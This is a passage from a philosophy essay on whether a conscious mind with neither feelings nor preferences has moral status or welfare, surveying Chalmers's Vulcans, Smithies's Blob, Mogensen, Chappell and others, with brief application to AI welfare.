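It is less clear whether we could blame the mind for not pressing the button. People blame each other for indifference as well as malice, as when a driver speeds past a school because he doesn't care whether he hits a child. A mind that ranks mass starvation equally with an end to it seems indifferent in the same way. But the driver cared more about getting home early than about the child's safety, and the thought of the child could have made him slow down. The mind has no such competing preference, and if nothing it knows can move it to act, blame seems misplaced. We wouldn't blame the apathetic police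 officer for not caring about his relatives. But we would blame a father for taking a drug to rid himself of preferences if his small son depended on him, whether or not we also blamed him for neglecting the boy afterwards.

Such a mind would have some advantages as an adviser on value. Nobody could bribe or flatter it, and it wouldn't care whether its clients liked it. A hospital committee deciding which of two patients should get a kidney might welcome a member with no favourites. But a mind without preferences wouldn't prefer honest answers to dishonest ones, or careful work to careless work. Its reliability would depend on its habits and training, so its clients would have to test it like an instrument. They could test its predictions, such as how many lives a vaccine will save, by comparing its past answers with what happened. Advice on how to weigh a long life against a happy one is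 much harder to check, and the mind would have learned its standards for that from people anyway.

Such a mind would also be bad at speaking up unprompted. A good friend who sees you about to sign a ruinous contract warns you before you ask, but the professor who lost his motivation never started a conversation with his neurologist. We could consult such a mind about value, but we shouldn't rely on it to look after anyone.

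### Vulcans and angels

The mind's shortcomings as an agent don't settle what we owe it, since we have many duties to babies, who have none themselves. A being has moral status if it matters in moral decisions for its own sake, as a dog does and a cup doesn't. Many philosophers think moral status depends on consciousness, the capacity for experience. We'll assume the mind at the button in the famine case is conscious, though the case leaves this open.

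Chalmers imagines Vulcans, named after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*, who consciously perceive, think and act. Unlike the television characters, they can't feel any pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to avoid an hour's drive, and wrong to kill five to save one human. But he would sacrifice five "zombies", which are as much like people as possible but aren't conscious, to save a human.

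Chalmers also argues from people whose feelings are very faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is strange that losing that last trace of feeling would make a huge moral difference. If they matter much less, then people with a narrow emotional range matter less than people with a wide one, which he also finds monstrous. The first half of this argument isn't decisive, because a tiny difference can be important when it separates something from nothing, as a very faint heartbeat separates a living patient from a dead one.

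Smithies replies that destroying something with no moral status can be monstrous. Flattening a rainforest to shorten a commute would be monstrous, even though he thinks a rainforest matters only because it affects beings with welfare, meaning beings whose lives can go well or badly for them. Chalmers answers that even if we stipulate that a Vulcan's death affects nobody else, killing it still seems about as bad as killing a human.

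Vulcans have goals, such as advancing science or helping the people around them, so they have preferences. A Vulcan who wanted to help would press the famine button. Much of our sympathy for Vulcans may come from imagining death cutting their projects short, and a mind without preferences has no projects.

Some philosophers don't think having goals is enough for moral status. In *Sentience, Vulcans, and Zombies* (2024), Shepherd discusses David DeGrazia's example of conscious angels who have no feelings and aim to do certain things simply because they are right. DeGrazia doubts that the angels have anything at stake, since they don't care emotionally whether they succeed. Shepherd finds both this view and Chalmers's opposite verdict somewhat compelling, but the harder he looks at such beings, the less sure he is that moral status requires feelings. He also mentions that the angels might have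 rights against interference even if nothing could benefit them.

### Feeling without ranking

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well for the one who lives it. Hedonists say that only pleasure and pain matter. Desire-satisfaction theorists say that only getting what one wants matters. Objective-list theorists say that several things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people, and that at least some are good for them whether or not they want them.

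A newborn animal may enjoy warmth and suffer in the cold without ever having compared the two. If it could think about both and endorse its feelings, we could infer that it preferred warmth, but it is too simple for that. Hedonists, and objective-list theorists who include pleasure and pain, would say that its life goes well when it is warm and badly when it is cold. The desire-satisfaction theory is harder to apply. An animal can want something without comparing it with anything else, so this one may want warmth without having a preference. If it has no desires either, the theory implies that freezing does it no harm, which is hard to believe.

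Smithies thinks primitive creatures without desires might still feel pleasure or displeasure in ways that affect their welfare, and that a being has moral status if and only if it can have such feelings. The "only if" is controversial, but almost everyone would agree that it is wrong to torment such an animal for fun. So a being can have moral status without having preferences.

### Ranking without feeling

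Vulcans and angels rank things but feel nothing good or bad. Hedonism implies that their lives can't go well or badly. A desire-satisfaction theory seems to imply that they can, since a Vulcan who wants to cure a disease may succeed or fail.

In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen (2024) argues that whether people benefit from getting what they want depends on what a desire is. In one sense, people want whatever they are motivated to bring about. In that sense, someone who leaves the last slice of pizza out of politeness gets what she most wants, yet she seems to have given something up for the sake of manners. Mogensen thinks the best explanation is that satisfying a desire benefits us only if the desire involves some positive emotion, such as enthusiasm. The polite diner felt that way about the pizza, but not about etiquette. If he is right, Vulcans without any emotions gain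 nothing from achieving their goals. Chalmers disagrees, and thinks desires based on value judgements matter morally about as much as those based on feeling.

Mogensen also questions whether emotions have to be conscious. He cites experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, who showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. The faces didn't change how people said they felt, but they affected how much thirsty people poured and drank. If there are unconscious emotions, a being that isn't conscious could perhaps have desires of the kind that matter.

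To test this, Mogensen borrows a story from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A scientist on a distant planet is about to cut open a small robot when its mother runs up and begs him to stop. The robots make art and form families, but they aren't conscious. Kagan thinks it would clearly be wrong to continue, because the robots are agents. Mogensen agrees but suspects that the robots' emotions explain our reaction. Corporations arguably have goals too, yet people generally aren't horrified when a court breaks one up. He admits that the story deserves limited weight, because it is hard to imagine a desperate mother who feels nothing.

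Shepherd challenges the view that moral status requires consciousness but not feelings by asking what makes Vulcans matter. A single experience of faint brightness seems to have no value, and it is unclear why many such experiences together would have any. If Vulcans matter because they are intelligent or pursue things of value, then zombies seem to matter too, since they can do the same. Chalmers partly accepts this. He says his views about zombies remain unsettled, and that in practice he would kill one conscious chicken to save a planet of zombies.

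Several of these writers apply their views to artificial intelligence. Shepherd thinks that progress in AI may one day produce beings resembling Vulcans or even zombies. Chalmers thinks AI systems could become conscious before they have feelings, in which case treating them as mere tools might be a moral catastrophe. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Mogensen said that most current language models may be unable to have emotions, because many theories tie emotion to awareness of one's own body. He adds in his paper that such theories may be too narrowly based on biological minds. The researcher Carl Shulman emphasizes desires and preferences more than consciousness. The post *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI systems* quotes his proposal that nobody should make AI systems work when they would prefer not to. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini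 have argued that some systems already have wellbeing according to desire-satisfaction and objective-list theories. Veit replied in 2026, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, that sentience should still be a requirement.

### Neither feeling nor ranking

Shulman's rule would not protect a mind without preferences, since such a mind would never prefer to stop working. If the mind also has no feelings, it fits Kant's description, quoted by Chalmers, of rational beings with no capacity for pleasure or displeasure. These beings would know about things without being moved by them, so "everything would be the same to them".

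Smithies's example of such a mind is the Blob, which drifts along the ocean floor. It is conscious and can think "that is red", but it can't move itself, and it is indifferent to red things and to its own survival. Smithies thinks we could damage or destroy a Blob but couldn't harm or wrong it. He relies on the philosopher Peter Railton's idea, often called the resonance constraint, that something is good for someone only if they would find it somewhat attractive, at least if they were rational and aware.

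One could reply that destroying the Blob deprives it of consciousness. Smithies thinks consciousness may be valuable in the way that life in a forest is, without being good for whoever has it. He imagines that an accident is about to leave him in a permanent coma, and says he wouldn't prefer experiencing only a monotonous tune to experiencing nothing. His example is persuasive about the tune, but less so about a mind that understands famines and can follow a proof.

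Chalmers considers minds of that kind, which he calls "pure thinkers". They have rich conscious thoughts about mathematics and philosophy, but no senses, feelings or motivation to act. He believes that killing one would be comparable to killing an ordinary human. He finds it attractive, though not obvious, that any kind of consciousness gives a being partial moral status and that conscious thought gives it full status. But he concedes that pure thinkers may want to think, and that it isn't clear whether one could have only a brute disposition to think. Killing a pure thinker that was indifferent between silence and a beautiful theorem seems less like killing a mathematician than killing one that was absorbed in its work, which is how we naturally picture them.

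An objective-list theory could support Chalmers. In his interview, Mogensen mentioned knowledge of deep truths, such as the ultimate fate of the universe, as something that might benefit a being regardless of its attitudes. A mind without preferences could have such knowledge, but anyone who accepts the resonance constraint will deny that it benefits the mind. Chalmers is inclined to reject the constraint, and suspects that a rational enough Blob would find its experience attractive anyway.

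| Mind | Hedonism | Desire satisfaction | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels but doesn't rank | Its life goes well or badly | The same, if it has desires that involve no comparison | Pleasure can benefit it |
| Ranks but doesn't feel | Nothing benefits or harms it | Success benefits it, unless only desires with emotion count | Knowledge and perhaps achievement can benefit it |
| Does neither | Nothing benefits or harms it | Nothing benefits or harms it | Knowledge can benefit it, if it needn't care about knowledge |

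### Wronging a mind that minds nothing

In the blog post *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020), Richard Chappell suggests that a Vulcan's welfare is stuck at zero, with nothing in its present life good or bad for it, and that this may itself be bad for it compared with the life it could have. If we could give it feelings, we would have a strong reason to do so for the Vulcan's sake. We might also have a reason to make a zombie conscious, but that would be more like creating a new person, since nobody is there yet to benefit. The Vulcan is already there and could look forward to its new life.

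Van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, supports this with the case of Constanze, whose illness leaves her conscious but with experiences that are neither good nor bad for her overall. He thinks we would wrong her if we could easily cure her and didn't, and that the same would be true if she had been born that way. He also thinks that if we had to choose between giving good experiences to someone like her and making an unconscious robot sentient, choosing the robot would be unfair to the person. He concludes that every conscious being has a level of welfare, even if it is zero, whereas an unconscious robot has no level at all. Lee, in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, also argues that consciousness makes something capable of being better or worse off, and defends this against the objection that some conscious beings might necessarily have a welfare level of zero.

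Chappell's point extends to a conscious mind with neither feelings nor preferences. Doctors already act on something like it. When LD, the kitchen aide, regained much of his drive, this seemed good for him, although he hadn't complained unprompted about lacking it. Chappell's point also gives us a reason not to kill such a mind if it could come to enjoy its life, because killing it would take that future away. The reason is weaker if the new life might be miserable, and it disappears if nothing could ever give the mind feelings or preferences. We would then have to rely on Chalmers's intuition about pure thinkers.

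So it seems we can wrong a mind by doing something it doesn't object to. For example, a surgeon who lets strangers in to stare at an anaesthetised patient wrongs her, even though she doesn't object at the time. But she would object if she knew, whereas a mind without preferences wouldn't object to anything.

We might still owe it respect. Mogensen borrows Warren Quinn's distinction between a morality of humanity, which promotes welfare, and a morality of respect, which lets rational agents run their own lives. He argues that an agent who reflects, judges what is worthwhile and acts accordingly could be owed respect even if nothing could benefit her. DeGrazia's angels might qualify, and if so, we would wrong them by locking them up. But a mind without preferences isn't trying to run its life in any particular way, so it is hard to see what we would be interfering with.

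If a mind without preferences once had them, we may have reason to respect what it wanted then. Suppose a monk spent twenty years trying to lose his preferences and finally succeeded. He no longer prefers his present state to any other, but giving him preferences again would undo what he worked for. It would override his earlier wish, much as ignoring a will overrides what a dead person wanted. We would have to weigh Chappell's reason for changing him against that wish. A mind that never had preferences has no earlier wish to override.
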